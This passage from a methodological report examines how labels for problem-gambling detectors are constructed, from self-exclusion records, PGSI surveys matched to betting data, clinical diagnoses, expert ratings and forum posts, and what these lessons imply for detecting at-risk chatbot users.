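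Luquiens and colleagues conclude that the stated motives are uninformative, and that some people who blame the software have a gambling problem they don't recognize or don't want to reveal to the company. An operator therefore can't make the label more accurate by discarding everyone who complains about the service.

The researchers read their results as support for the view that all self-excluders are problem gamblers, which doesn't follow because they had no questionnaire or clinical assessment to check it against. Similar deposits could instead mean that money and playing time don't indicate who has a gambling problem. The classification of motives is also debatable, because one of the "addiction" reasons was not wanting to play online poker any more. The researchers defended this choice partly by searching Google for a similar phrase and finding that 20 of 22 results concerned gambling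 problems. Leaving out customers who gave this reason did not change the findings.

Philander's comparison of bwin account closers had the same design, in that the non-cases had also left but for a different stated reason. Its results were close to guessing. When the non-cases are ordinary customers, as in the work of Percy and of Finkenwirth, AUCs are about 0.75 to 0.79. The models may be detecting active gamblers who are about to leave, whatever their reason. Finkenwirth and colleagues suggest that people who cite dissatisfaction often have gambling problems too, so the labels in comparisons among people who left were wrong. A researcher would need an independent measure of harm to tell which explanation is right.

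### Keeping only customers with longer histories

An obvious way to improve the label is to drop self-excluders who hardly played. Catania and Griffiths advise operators to monitor the more intense gamblers who have been on the site for at least a month. A 30-day minimum would discard 68% of the self-excluders in their own sample. The remaining third had spent £723 on average, compared with £292 for those discarded and £2,584 for customers who declared an addiction.

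Stricter filters haven't improved the models' scores. Finkenwirth and colleagues first required at least 200 bets, which a player can place in less than half an hour on an online slot machine. When they required ten sessions instead, the number of self-excluders fell from 2,157 to 1,776 and the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.73. In their 2022 study, Hopfgartner and colleagues tried minimums of one to four gambling days and found no practical difference. These comparisons don't show whether the labels became more accurate, because the researchers could score the models only against the self-exclusion records.

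The filter also removes people who come to harm quickly. Suppose Erik joins a site on Friday, loses £3,000 by Sunday and self-excludes. A 30-day minimum would delete him from the training data. If the test set had the same minimum, missing customers like him would not lower a detector's score, even though an operator would very much want to catch them. No filter on self-excluders can add Ben to the cases, because he never self-excludes.

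### Counting both kinds of error

To measure how often self-exclusion mislabels customers, a researcher needs their self-exclusion history and an independent measure of problem gambling. PwC's *Remote Gambling Research* (2017), a report for GambleAware, has both for 10,635 customers of four British operators. It found that 80% of problem gamblers had never self-excluded, and that only 31% of past self-excluders were problem gamblers. The report calls customers who scored 8 or more on the PGSI "self-defined problem gamblers", whether or not they would describe themselves that way.

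About 6.35% of the respondents scored that high. In a group of 10,000 similar customers, the percentages work out as follows.

| | PGSI 8 or more | PGSI below 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has self-excluded | 127 | 283 | 410 |
| Has never self-excluded | 508 | 9,082 | 9,590 |
| Total | 635 | 9,365 | 10,000 |

Using self-exclusion as the label would correctly identify 127 problem gamblers, miss 508, and wrongly label 283 other people as problem gamblers. As a detector, self-exclusion would have a sensitivity of 20%, a specificity of 97% and a precision of 31%. Any detector's score against this label will partly reflect these errors.

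Most of the 283 have some trouble with gambling. Among the 442 actual respondents who had self-excluded, 137 scored 8 or more, 222 were in the moderate-risk band, 63 were low risk and only 20 scored zero. Counting a score of 3 or more as a case raises precision from 31% to 81%, but sensitivity falls to 12% because the survey had 2,403 moderate-risk gamblers and few of them had ever self-excluded.

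Self-exclusion is therefore fairly good evidence of at least some difficulty. One in five problem gamblers had done it, compared with about one in 200 of those who scored zero. Never having self-excluded is very weak evidence that a customer is not a problem gambler, since in the table it lowers the chance only from 6.4% to 5.3%.

The survey asked whether people had ever self-excluded, but its PGSI questions covered only the past 12 months. Someone who self-excluded during a crisis in 2012 and has since recovered therefore counts as mislabelled, although the label may have been right at the time. PwC also surveyed only recently active customers, which leaves out people who self-excluded long ago and stayed away. The 31% therefore applies better to a label such as Finkenwirth's, which marks current customers for any past self-exclusion, than to a self-exclusion from last week.

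### Customers' emails and Reddit posts

In 2015, Haefeli, Lischer and Haeusler tried to predict self-exclusion from 1,008 emails that self-excluders and a control group had sent to an operator. According to Catania and Griffiths, the frequency and tone of a customer's messages helped to predict self-exclusion. Finkenwirth and colleagues give the AUC as 0.78, about as good as the models based on betting.

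Griffiths and Auer describe warning signs found in a related study of 150 self-excluders and 150 controls. The self-excluders contacted customer services increasingly often in the six months before they excluded themselves, doubted the results of games, and raised problems with their accounts and payments. They were also more likely to be threatening or abusive. The study correctly predicted 76.6% of the self-exclusions, but Griffiths and Auer don't report how many controls it wrongly flagged.

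A customer who sends an email doubting the results and threatening the staff may be losing control of his gambling, or he may be angry about a late payout. If many people self-exclude because they are annoyed with the operator, a detector can score well with self-exclusion as a label by finding angry customers.

PwC provides a partial check, because it compared customers by PGSI score instead. At one operator, 96 problem gamblers contacted customer services an average of 7.0 times a year, compared with 4.7 times for 100 non-problem gamblers. Problem gamblers also raised account-related matters more than twice as often. Frequent contact was therefore associated with gambling problems in this small sample, but PwC counted only contacts and topics and did not analyse tone.

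The emails are text, but the label still comes from an action outside them. A detector trained on these labels learns whatever tends to precede the action, and nobody has to judge from a message whether the writer sounds harmed.

The eRisk competition's gambling task, introduced in 2021, uses people's statements as labels instead of their actions. eRisk is a series of shared tests for software that looks for early signs of mental health problems in social media posts. In the gambling task, entrants receive Reddit users' posts in chronological order and must decide as early as possible whether each user is a pathological gambler. The labels are based on what the users declared about themselves, not on a clinician's examination or an operator's records.

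A person who writes "I'm addicted to gambling" gives a clearer reason for the label than a person who self-excludes. But people write this only if they recognize the problem and are willing to discuss it in public, so a problem gambler who tells no one would be labeled a control. The timing of the addiction is also uncertain, because many people describe it only after they have stopped gambling.

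With such labels, a detector might also succeed by recognizing the topic of the posts rather than the writer's problem, because people who declare a gambling problem probably write about gambling more than most Reddit users do. A benchmark can test for this by including controls who discuss poker or football odds every day and have no apparent problem. It should also remove the declaration from the posts the detector reads, or a keyword search could identify the people who made one.

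### What chatbot users do

Chatbot companies can also record actions. Each of the four below could serve as a label, and each has cases like Anna's and Ben's.

| Action | A true case it could miss | A non-case it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a helpline link | A user in danger who ignores the link | A parent looking for help for a child |
| Deleting the account | A distressed user who stays up talking to the chatbot every night | A user who switches to a competitor |
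| Reporting a reply | A user who welcomes a harmful reply | A user annoyed by a refusal |
| Declaring a diagnosis | A user who has never seen a doctor | A user who recovered years ago |

Of the four actions, only declarations of a diagnosis have been studied substantially, and mostly on social media rather than in chatbot conversations. No published benchmark appears to have checked whether the other three identify chatbot users in trouble. Self-exclusion missed four in five problem gamblers despite its plausible link to problem gambling, which is a reason to check these three actions before using any of them as a label.

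Deleting an account looks most like the bwin closures, but its usefulness as a label depends on the harm. OpenAI tracks heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, among other problems. A user who feels too attached might well delete the account to break the habit, much as a gambler self-excludes. Suicidal users have no such obvious reason to leave, so deletion may not be a sign of suicide risk.

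A report about a reply is a judgement of what the chatbot wrote. Such reports could help build a test of chatbot replies, but they are poor labels for the user's state, because a user with delusions may be delighted with a reply that encourages the delusions.

Clicking a helpline link is closer to seeking help, though it takes far less commitment than giving up gambling for six months. Users click out of curiosity or for a friend, and they can click only if the company shows them the link. Naming a trusted contact in ChatGPT is even more like wearing a seat belt, because a sensible person might do it long before any crisis.

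An imperfect label is much less precise when the condition is rare. Suppose that clicking a helpline link had the same sensitivity and specificity as self-exclusion in PwC's survey, marking 20% of true cases and 3% of everybody else. If the true cases were the 0.15% of weekly users in OpenAI's estimate for possible suicidal planning or intent, a group of 100,000 users would contain 150 of them. The label would correctly mark 30, along with about 3,000 other people. Its precision would be 1%, compared with 31% for self-exclusion among the gamblers in the survey.

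Actions may be more useful when a transcript leaves a case open, as Dana's does. If she clicked a helpline link straight after asking who might take her dog, the click would be new evidence about her. Such evidence would also help a gambling researcher who has only bets and payments. Dana's click wouldn't prove that she was in danger, since she might want the number for her story, and not clicking would prove even less.

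## Using questionnaires matched to records

A questionnaire can reach people whose recorded actions don't identify them. Ben never self-excludes or writes to customer services, but he might admit on an anonymous form that he bets more than he can afford to lose. Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) see this as the key advantage of PGSI answers over self-exclusion in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Researchers can join each person's answers to their betting records and train a detector on the pairs.

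### From an email to a matched record

PwC's survey for GambleAware used a procedure that later studies mostly share. In April and May 2016, Bet365, Ladbrokes, Sky Betting & Gaming and William Hill emailed more than 160,000 British customers who had made more than one deposit and more than five transactions in the past year. Each email contained a link, with a code unique to the customer, to a 12-question survey on PwC's own system. PwC offered a prize draw for ten iPads. The operators then sent PwC up to two years of account data for each of the 10,635 people who answered, labelled with the same code. This let PwC match answers to accounts without learning the customers' names or showing the operators their survey scores.

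Researchers also need the customers' permission. In France, participants gave written consent online. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* describes 9,145 users of Quebec's public gambling site recruited in 2019 and another 11,258 recruited in 2022. They agreed to release their records when they answered the PGSI.

The researchers next choose a cut-off, usually 8, and turn each score into a label. They summarize each customer's betting from before the survey date and fit a model to predict the label. A model can learn patterns that hold only for the people it was fitted to, so they test it on others. They often use 80% of respondents for training and 20% for testing. PwC divided its respondents into ten groups and, for each group, tested a model fitted to the other nine.

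The questions should cover the same period as the records. Carla stopped gambling in March but correctly scored 10 in December, because the PGSI asks about the past 12 months. *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems* (Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues, 2022) reduced the mismatch between the two periods in a survey of French gamblers. Whenever a gambler gave any answer other than "never" to a PGSI question about the past 12 months, the survey repeated the question for the past 30 days. Carla would have scored 0 on the 30-day questions. The study used the 30-day score as the label and the last four months of betting as the input.

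### How well the models do

Several teams have now built such models. Auer and Griffiths (2022) studied 945 players of a European online casino. In *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2026) studied players on a North American site that also offers lotteries, bingo and sports betting. In *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed customers of two Australian betting sites. Part of their funding came from a research centre's grant that was funded by the gambling company Bally's. The table gives the AUC of each study's best model without survey answers as inputs, although PwC's included a few demographic answers. A case is a score of 8 or more.

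| Study | Whose records | People modelled | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Customers of four British operators | 4,622 | 0.91 |
| Loto-Québec study | Users of Quebec's public gambling site | 9,145 | 0.83 |
| Perrot and colleagues | French poker players, horse-race bettors and sports bettors | 7,359 | 0.82 |
| Auer and Griffiths (2026) | Players on one North American site | 963 | 0.79 |
| Perrot and colleagues | French online lottery players | 5,079 | 0.76 |
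| Heirene and colleagues | Customers of two Australian betting sites | 1,470 | 0.75 |
| Auer and Griffiths (2022) | Players at one European casino | 945 | 0.73 |

The samples differ too much for these results to rank the models. PwC compared people who scored 8 or more only with people who scored 0, which makes the task easier. Its model had an AUC of 0.75 with demographic facts such as age, sex and marital status, and 0.91 with a year of betting behaviour added.

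Auer and Griffiths suspect that the Loto-Québec figure is inflated for a different reason. People needed only one bet in the previous 12 months to enter that sample, so it probably included many who had almost stopped gambling. Suppose that 1,000 customers include 100 cases, all of them active, and that half of the 900 non-cases are inactive. A detector can rank every case above the inactive half using only whether each customer still bets. If its AUC against the active half is only 0.70, its overall AUC is the average of 1 and 0.70, or 0.85. An operator would gain little from those easy comparisons, since it has no reason to contact customers who have already left.

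The French data offer a rough check on this. Perrot and colleagues excluded 813 people who had not gambled in the past 30 days and 1,134 with new accounts, and got 0.82. Another team used all 9,306 answers to the same survey with a full year of records, and got 0.88. The two teams also used different inputs and models, so the inactive customers may explain only part of the gap.

The lottery result is very uncertain because only 11 people in the French lottery test set scored 8 or more. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.59 to 0.93, so the model could be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent.

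The results also depend on the cut-off. Among the French bettors, the AUC was 0.82 for a score of 8 or more, 0.80 for 5 or more and 0.72 for 1 or more. Perrot and colleagues also tried to sort people into four groups, as an operator with several risk levels would want to do. The model could tell the extremes apart but could not place people in the middle. Of the 107 people in the test set who scored 5 to 7, it put 8 in the right group, 56 in the group above and 29 in the group with no problem.

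All the models have low precision. The French model flagged 383 of the 1,472 people in its test set, and 83 of those flagged (22%) scored 8 or more. The Australian models had a precision of 33% to 50%, according to the University of Sydney's summary. The North American model with the highest AUC had a precision of 23%, compared with about 17% for flagging people at random, and it found only 52% of the problem gamblers.

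To find out how accurate a detector needs to be, Murch and colleagues asked 107 Canadian online gamblers to judge 36 imaginary detectors from charts of their error rates. On average, the answers implied that a detector needs a sensitivity of about 74% and a specificity of about 69% before anybody uses it in the real world. The French bettors' model meets both thresholds, with a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 78%, but the North American model's sensitivity is too low.

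However, the participants were deliberately not shown how common gambling problems are, so they couldn't see what their standard would mean in practice. Among 1,000 customers like the French bettors, of whom 7.4% are cases, a detector that just met the standard would flag 55 of the 74 cases and 283 other people, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. The participants might have asked for a higher specificity if they had known this.

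### Who answers, and how honestly

Most people who are emailed a questionnaire don't complete it. PwC's response rate was 6.5%. The French regulator wrote to 840,797 people, of whom 9,306 (1.1%) completed the survey, and the French lottery operator had a response rate of 1.9%.

PwC's respondents differed from the operators' whole customer base. About 76% of respondents placed more than 100 bets a year, against 64% of all customers. About 49% had played casino games, against 14%, and 21% were under 30, against 35%. These differences arose partly because PwC invited only active customers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of people declining to answer. Researchers can correct for age or betting volume by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but they can't correct for shame this way because operators have no record of it.

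The share of people scoring 8 or more varies enormously between samples:

- 0.8% of the French lottery players
- 6.3% of PwC's respondents
- 7.4% of the French bettors
- 13% of the North American players
- 26% of the European casino players

The type of gambling explains some of this range. On the North American site, 6.3% of people who played only the lottery scored 8 or more, compared with 17% of everyone else. But recruitment probably matters too. The European casino kept the PGSI in the "Responsible Gaming" section of its website without inviting anyone to take it, and Auer and Griffiths (2022) studied the players who filled it in there. Among those who scored 8 or more, 46% had taken a break from play in the previous 30 days. In PwC's survey, only 20% of problem gamblers had *ever* self-excluded. The two measures aren't identical, since a play break can be short, but the gap suggests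 that the casino's sample included many people who had already noticed a problem and started to act on it.

Those breaks also distort the betting records. The casino's problem gamblers had deposited less in the past month than the other players (€432 against €631) and had gambled on fewer days, although they lost far more on the days they played. A detector trained on this sample could learn to treat low total spending as a warning sign, which might be right for people who visit a responsible gambling page but wrong for Ben.

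Perrot and colleagues argue that their samples seem representative because the shares of problem gamblers are close to those in a French national survey. This is weak evidence. The national figures were 4.0% for poker, 5.9% for sports betting and 6.2% for horse racing, all below the 7.4% in the sample. Men made up 90% of the sample, against 72% to 82% nationally. Even if the shares of problem gamblers matched perfectly, that wouldn't show that the problem gamblers who answered resemble those who didn't.

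To see how uneven response rates affect a benchmark, suppose an operator has 100,000 customers, of whom 3,000 are problem gamblers. Suppose also that 2% of the problem gamblers and 1% of the other customers answer the survey.

| | Problem gamblers | Others | Share who are cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 3,000 | 97,000 | 3.0% |
| Respondents | 60 | 970 | 5.8% |

Among the respondents, a detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80% in both groups would flag 42 cases and 194 others, a precision of 18%. Among all customers, it would flag 2,100 cases and 19,400 others, a precision of 10%. The benchmark would therefore make the detector look nearly twice as precise as it is. The error could be worse, because this example assumes that the 60 problem gamblers who answered are typical of the 3,000. If they are the ones who deposit most often and most obviously, the detector's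 sensitivity among all customers is also below 70%, and the survey data would not show it.

People who do answer may understate their problems. Customers of the European casino who filled in the PGSI gave their answers to the casino itself. Auer and Griffiths note that in many jurisdictions, an operator that rates somebody as high-risk must stop sending them marketing or bonuses, or bar them from some products. A customer who knows this has a reason to tick "sometimes" instead of "almost always". PwC's codes removed that reason, at least for customers who believed the promise of anonymity. None of these studies measured how much people understate their problems. Interviews would be one way to find out, and the protocol for the *Characteristics and prediction of risky gambling behaviour study* combines betting records and two online surveys with in-person clinical interviews.

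Some people barely read the questions. At the European casino, 60 of the 1,287 people who completed the PGSI scored the maximum of 27, while only 8 scored 26. Auer and Griffiths suspected that many of the 60 had clicked "almost always" nine times. The casino had recorded how long each person took, so the researchers removed 342 fast responders, and the number of people scoring 27 fell to 11.

Setting a minimum completion time requires judgement. In the 2026 study, a minimum of 30 seconds would have left 2,069 people, one minute left 1,611, and 90 seconds would have left 378. The researchers chose one minute, as in earlier work. But someone with no gambling problem can truthfully answer "never" nine times in well under a minute. Of the 519 people removed, 201 had scored 0. Some of them were probably careless and others were just quick, and a minimum time can't separate the two groups.

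### Betting that the operator never sees

The PGSI asks about all of a person's gambling, but the records usually come from one company. PwC tried to narrow the gap by asking customers to think only of their online gambling, though someone who is short of rent money after betting both online and in shops would struggle to say which losses were responsible. Even online, 503 of the 675 problem gamblers (75%) used more than one gambling site, compared with about half of the people who scored 0. About 80% of the problem gamblers also gambled in betting shops, casinos or other premises.

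Suppose Grace deposits £200 a month at each of five gambling sites. Each operator sees only £200, but her PGSI score reflects the full £1,000. If a researcher matches her score to one operator's records, a detector trained on that pair learns to associate £200 a month with a severe problem, which is wrong for most customers who spend that much. In testing, the detector will probably miss Grace, and the benchmark will count this as an error even though no detector could have identified her from those records.

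PwC sorted customers with at least a year of records into nine groups by betting style. Four of the groups bet heavily and contained 78% of the problem gamblers. In the other five, where people appeared to bet little, the problem gamblers used unusually many other sites. PwC concluded that they probably did much of their betting elsewhere, and restricted its later analysis to the four heavy groups.

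This made the model look more precise, but it also excluded the hidden cases. At PwC's middle threshold, the model found 62% of the problem gamblers in the four groups. Those groups held only 78% of the problem gamblers, so the model found about 48% of the total. An operator using the same approach would never flag Grace on any of her five sites.

One remedy is to get the records from a source that has data from every operator. The French regulator receives betting data from all the companies it licenses for poker, horse racing and sports, and it merged each person's accounts before giving the data to Perrot and colleagues. Their model's AUC of 0.82 is higher than those of the European casino, North American and Australian models above, but slightly below the 0.83 from Loto-Québec's single site. The samples differ in too many other ways to tell whether merging the accounts helped.

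The merged data still left out betting shops, lotteries and online casinos, which some people in France use even though online casinos are illegal there. The survey had asked people where they mostly gambled and which games had caused their problems, so the researchers could check how many of the model's errors involved gambling outside the data. The model missed 27 of the 110 problem gamblers in the test set. Twelve of those 27 gambled mainly offline or blamed their problems on a type of gambling that the data didn't cover.

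Perrot and colleagues then removed the errors that they could explain in this way, along with some false alarms that might have come from people who had recently recovered. The share of problem gamblers correctly identified rose from 75% (83 of 110) to 85% (83 of 98). The calculation helps explain the errors, but it isn't a fair estimate of performance because it drops people only when the model got them wrong. People who gambled mainly offline stayed in if the model classified them correctly. An operator couldn't repeat the calculation either, because it doesn't know which of its customers gamble mainly offline. Auer and Griffiths nonetheless report 85% as the model's result, without mentioning the correction.

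Asking customers how many betting accounts they hold is another possible remedy, but it barely helped when the Australian study tested it. According to the University of Sydney's summary, account data alone gave an AUC of 0.752, and adding the number of accounts raised it to 0.758. Even if the model's data includes the fact that Grace has four other accounts, it doesn't include what she does with them.

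A question about satisfaction with one's gambling raised the AUC much more, to 0.837 by itself and to 0.850 together with the number of accounts. The summary recommends that operators consider short questions of this kind. However, customers answered the satisfaction question in the same survey as the PGSI, which includes questions about whether they feel guilty about gambling or think they have a problem. People who are unhappy about their gambling will tend to say so in both. Part of the gain may therefore come from using one answer to predict a very similar one, and the gain could shrink if the operator asked the question months earlier, or if customers knew that their answer might lose them a bonus.

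Bank records give a more complete view of a person's gambling. In *The relationship between gambling behaviour and gambling-related harm*, David Zendle and Philip Newall (2024) linked British gamblers' PGSI answers to their bank transactions. They used open banking, which lets customers share their account's payment records with a third party. Grace's bank statement would show her payments to all five sites, so the researcher wouldn't need the operators' cooperation or a regulator's database.

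Bank data lack detail about how people gamble. A statement shows a £50 payment to a casino but not whether the customer spent it on one spin or 500, or at what time of night. It also omits cash bets and can miss payments made through an electronic wallet or a second bank. Gamblers who agree to show a researcher their bank statements may be an even more unusual group than those who answer an email.

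A benchmark could usefully combine the two kinds of record. Researchers would give the detector only one operator's data, as in practice, and use the bank data to measure how much of each person's gambling took place with that operator. They could then report sensitivity separately for problem gamblers who bet mostly on that operator's site and for those who bet mostly elsewhere. Low sensitivity would point to a poor detector in the first group and to the limits of one company's records in the second.

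### Surveys joined to chatbot use

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did something similar with ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Very heavy users tended to report more signs of dependence, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues.

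The same collaboration ran a four-week experiment, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT through text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, to report more problematic use, and to socialize less.

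The experiment assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have talked to it more. This uncertainty matters less for a detector than for a doctor or a regulator, because a sign can be useful without being a cause. The bigger limitation is that neither study trained a detector on the questionnaire scores and tested it on other people, so there is no AUC, sensitivity or precision to compare with the gambling results. A correlation across 981 people can be real but still far too weak to pick out individuals.

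The studies also leave out many of the people a safety team would worry about. The experiment recruited adults willing to follow instructions for a month, which excludes teenagers and probably most people in an acute crisis. Its questionnaires covered loneliness and dependence but not suicidal thoughts. The survey included only users who chose to answer, as PwC's did.

Dependence on a chatbot is the closest match to problem gambling, because the company's records contain the behaviour that causes the trouble. Depression and suicidal thoughts may not appear in the records. If someone is severely depressed but uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets, no detector could find the depression in the transcripts, yet a benchmark labelled from a depression questionnaire would count that user as a miss.

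One suitable questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which doctors commonly use to screen for depression. It has nine questions, each scored from 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27, as on the PGSI. It covers only the past two weeks, which makes it easier to match with recent conversations. The ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Researchers could ask volunteers to complete the PHQ-9 and donate their chat histories, which would give labels that don't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. Dana's answer to the ninth question would be better evidence than the remark about next month or the question about the dog.

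Getting enough cases would be hard. If a company invited a million users and 1.1% answered, as in France, it would have 11,000 respondents. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is OpenAI's weekly estimate for its users, there would be about 16 cases, and a test set with a fifth of the respondents would hold about three. PwC got 675 problem gamblers from a much smaller mailing. A benchmark for depression would be easier to fill because depression is far more common, but it would not test how well a detector finds suicidal planning.

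PwC's anonymous codes would also cause a problem in a chatbot study that they didn't cause in gambling. If a respondent says he thinks nearly every day about killing himself, researchers who hold only a code can't contact him. If they keep names so they can help, some people will answer less honestly or not at all. Researchers could show helplines to everyone who gives a worrying answer, but they would still have to decide whether to keep names before sending the first invitation.

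The one-site problem is also worse with chatbots. Many people use more than one. If Dana wrote her short story with ChatGPT and asked Claude about the dog, neither company could connect the two conversations. A donated ChatGPT history would also leave out temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, and donors can delete ordinary conversations before they hand over the rest. The conversations that people hide or delete are likely to include some of the most revealing ones.

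A gambler's bets on one site are a sample of all their gambling. Grace's £200 is a fifth of her spending, and its timing may resemble that of the rest. But a chatbot user may use one service for work and another to talk about despair, so the conversations that a company can see may contain no trace of the ones it can't. There is also no equivalent of a bank statement to show what happened on other services. A phone's usage log could show that Dana spent two hours in another chatbot's app on Friday night, but not what she wrote there.

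## Using clinicians and trained raters as the source of labels

Clinicians and trained raters can label people who have never answered a questionnaire or blocked an account, but the label depends on what they examine. A psychiatrist could interview Ben and diagnose gambling disorder. A psychologist who has never met him could read his betting records and rate how worrying they look. If Ben wrote about his debts on a forum, a trained rater could decide whether the post describes a gambling problem. Of the three, only the psychiatrist can ask him about the rent, and the forum rater can label the post without knowing whether it is true.

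### Diagnosed patients and the Spanish model

Spain's gambling regulator, the DGOJ, set out to build a detector from the betting records of diagnosed patients. Its *Resolución de 18 de septiembre de 2023* (DGOJ, 2023) contains an agreement with Bellvitge University Hospital, whose specialists diagnose gambling disorder through interviews and screening questionnaires. The hospital would ask patients who had held an online account with a licensed operator to release their data. For each patient who agreed, it would send the regulator a name, an identity number, contact details and proof of the diagnosis. The regulator could then find the patient's bets in the data that operators already make available to it. The state gazette, the BOE, also published agreements for the same project with FEJAR (BOE, 2023), a federation of associations for people with gambling problems, and with AZAJER, a treatment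 centre.

The figure of 506 patients comes from SoloAzar's *Gaming in Spain 2025* (2025), a trade-press report of a talk by the regulator's head, Mikel Arana. The report describes the patients as clinically diagnosed and gives the model's accuracy as over 80%. The regulator's own press release (DGOJ, 2026) mentions real data from "more than 500" people but does not mention diagnoses. These people had probably been diagnosed, since the hospital agreement required proof of diagnosis.

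Neither account describes the comparison group, and the accuracy figure means little without that information. If the regulator compared the 506 patients with 2,024 other customers, a model that flagged nobody would be 80% accurate. How the regulator chose the other customers also matters. A random sample would include some undiagnosed people like Ben, and the model would learn to treat them as non-cases. Choosing only customers with no sign of trouble would avoid this but make the test easier, as it did when PwC compared people who scored 8 or more on the PGSI with people who scored 0.

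The accuracy figure also comes from an early version of the model, which had 81 variables when Arana gave the talk in June 2025. SBC News' *DGOJ advances AI Gambling Risks Project on unclear timeline* (2025) reports 60 variables by September, and Tupikova's *Spain Reopens Consultation on the 48-Variable Algorithm* (2026) reports 48 in the current draft.

Arana had planned to have the model in full use by the first quarter of 2026, but in October 2026 it was still a proposal. The DGOJ opened a first public consultation in August 2025 (*Anuncio de la Dirección General de Ordenación del Juego*, 2025). *DGOJ moves to end operator-by-operator gambling risk detection under new consultation* (Evans, 2026) reports that this round drew comments about the model's cost and accuracy. The regulator then reopened the consultation from 13 to 22 October 2026, after what Tupikova describes as a data protection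 review. Under the proposal, every licensed online operator would run the model in the first week of each month on its customers' previous 183 days of activity.

DLA Piper's *Spanish Gambling Regulator works on a standardized mechanism* (2025), a law firm's summary of the first draft, explains that the regulator would supply the trained model. The regulator can see a patient's bets with every licensed operator, but each operator would run the model only on its own records. If the regulator trained the model on patients' combined betting, a customer like Grace, who spreads her gambling over five sites, would look to each operator a fifth as active as the patients she resembles. Arana said that most Spanish players stay with one or two operators, so the problem may be smaller in Spain than in PwC's British sample.

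A sample of patients leaves out people at several stages. Many problem gamblers never seek help. Others go to a clinic but gamble only offline, or don't want a government office to have their name next to a psychiatric diagnosis. Bellvitge hospital treated 215 people for gambling disorder in 2022, of whom 89 gambled online. At that rate the hospital would need almost six years to recruit 506 online gamblers, even if every one of them agreed.

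About 91% of the gambling patients Bellvitge saw between 2005 and 2022 were men. If the 506 had the same mix, only about 45 would be women, and a model could easily miss patterns more common among women. A test set drawn from the same clinics would also contain too few women to reveal this weakness.

Treatment can also affect the betting records. SoloAzar's report lists self-exclusion followed by relapse among the patterns the model looks for. Some patients may have self-excluded because a therapist told them to, in which case the model would partly be detecting that someone is in treatment. Using only the bets from before a patient's first appointment would prevent this. It would also make the training data more like the records of the people an operator needs to find, most of whom haven't had an appointment.

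The regulator estimates that the model could raise detection rates by ten percentage points, according to Focus Gaming News' *Spanish gambling reforms put to public consultation*. Checking that estimate would require a list of true cases among ordinary customers. The patients' diagnoses are good evidence that they are cases, but give no information about customers who have never seen a clinician.

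### Experts who read betting histories

Some commercial detectors are trained on ratings from experts who review customers' records without meeting the customers. The Danish company Mindway AI, for example, markets a detector called GameScanner that it trained on experts' assessments of gamblers. In this kind of labelling, a psychologist rates a customer's risk from their deposits, stakes and playing times, and the developer fits a model that predicts ratings for customers no expert has assessed.

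Using expert raters avoids the low response rates of surveys, because experts can rate a random sample of customers without the customers' cooperation. Experts can also consider a customer's whole history. For example, they may interpret five deposits in one night differently if the customer had just cancelled a withdrawal.

The main objection to expert labels is that other researchers can't reproduce them. Suppose three psychologists rate a customer's risk as 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and the company records the average, 5. Three other psychologists might average 7 for the same customer. An outsider could find out how much the choice of experts matters only if the company published the records it showed them, their instructions and each expert's separate ratings. Marionneau and colleagues found that companies rarely disclose that much.

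Expert labels are circular in the same way as labels made from betting patterns, because the experts see the same bets as the detector. Publishing everything would not change this. If the experts wrongly believe that night-time play is a sign of addiction, the detector will learn the same mistake and still agree with them almost perfectly. The experts would also give Grace a low rating on each of her five sites.

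A developer could test the experts by showing them the records of customers who have also completed the PGSI, with the scores hidden. If the experts' rankings matched the PGSI scores no better than a ranking by number of betting days, their ratings would not be worth the expense.

### Forum posts labelled by diagnostic criteria

Raters who judge a text can have everything they need for the label in front of them. In *Automatic detection of problem-gambling signs from online texts using large language models*, Smith, Reiter and Peters (2023) tried this with a German gambling forum. Their detector was a version of BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by current standards, so the study's labelling is now more useful than its scores.

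The researchers took 168 opening posts from the forum's addiction section and 336 from its other sections. Posts in the addiction section were about twice as long on average, so the researchers chose posts of similar length from the other sections. Otherwise the detector could have succeeded by counting words. The annotators didn't know which section a post came from.

A post counted as a case if it contained at least one statement about addictive gambling, problems caused by gambling, or distorted beliefs about it, such as faith in a lucky streak. The criteria came from the DSM-5 (the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses) and a questionnaire on gambling beliefs. This gave 138 cases and 348 non-cases.

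Although the criteria come from the DSM-5, these labels are not diagnoses. The DSM-5 requires several symptoms within twelve months, which a single post can't establish, so Smith and colleagues dropped that requirement. They also counted posts about past problems and other people's problems. A mother's post about her son's gambling debts would therefore count as a case, as would a post about past problems by a man who stopped gambling ten years ago. The labels suit a moderator who wants to find posts about problem gambling, but a gambling company that used them to decide which customers to phone might call people who have no current gambling problem.

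The study reports a precision of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.71. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, these figures imply a sensitivity of about 57%. The detector was nearly always right when it flagged a post, but it missed about four in ten of the posts it should have flagged.

The researchers left 11 inconclusive posts out of the training data. Some were by people who asked about addiction and seemed to mean themselves but didn't admit it. Dana's question about her dog is similar. Removing such posts gives cleaner labels, but a detector in use would still have to classify them.

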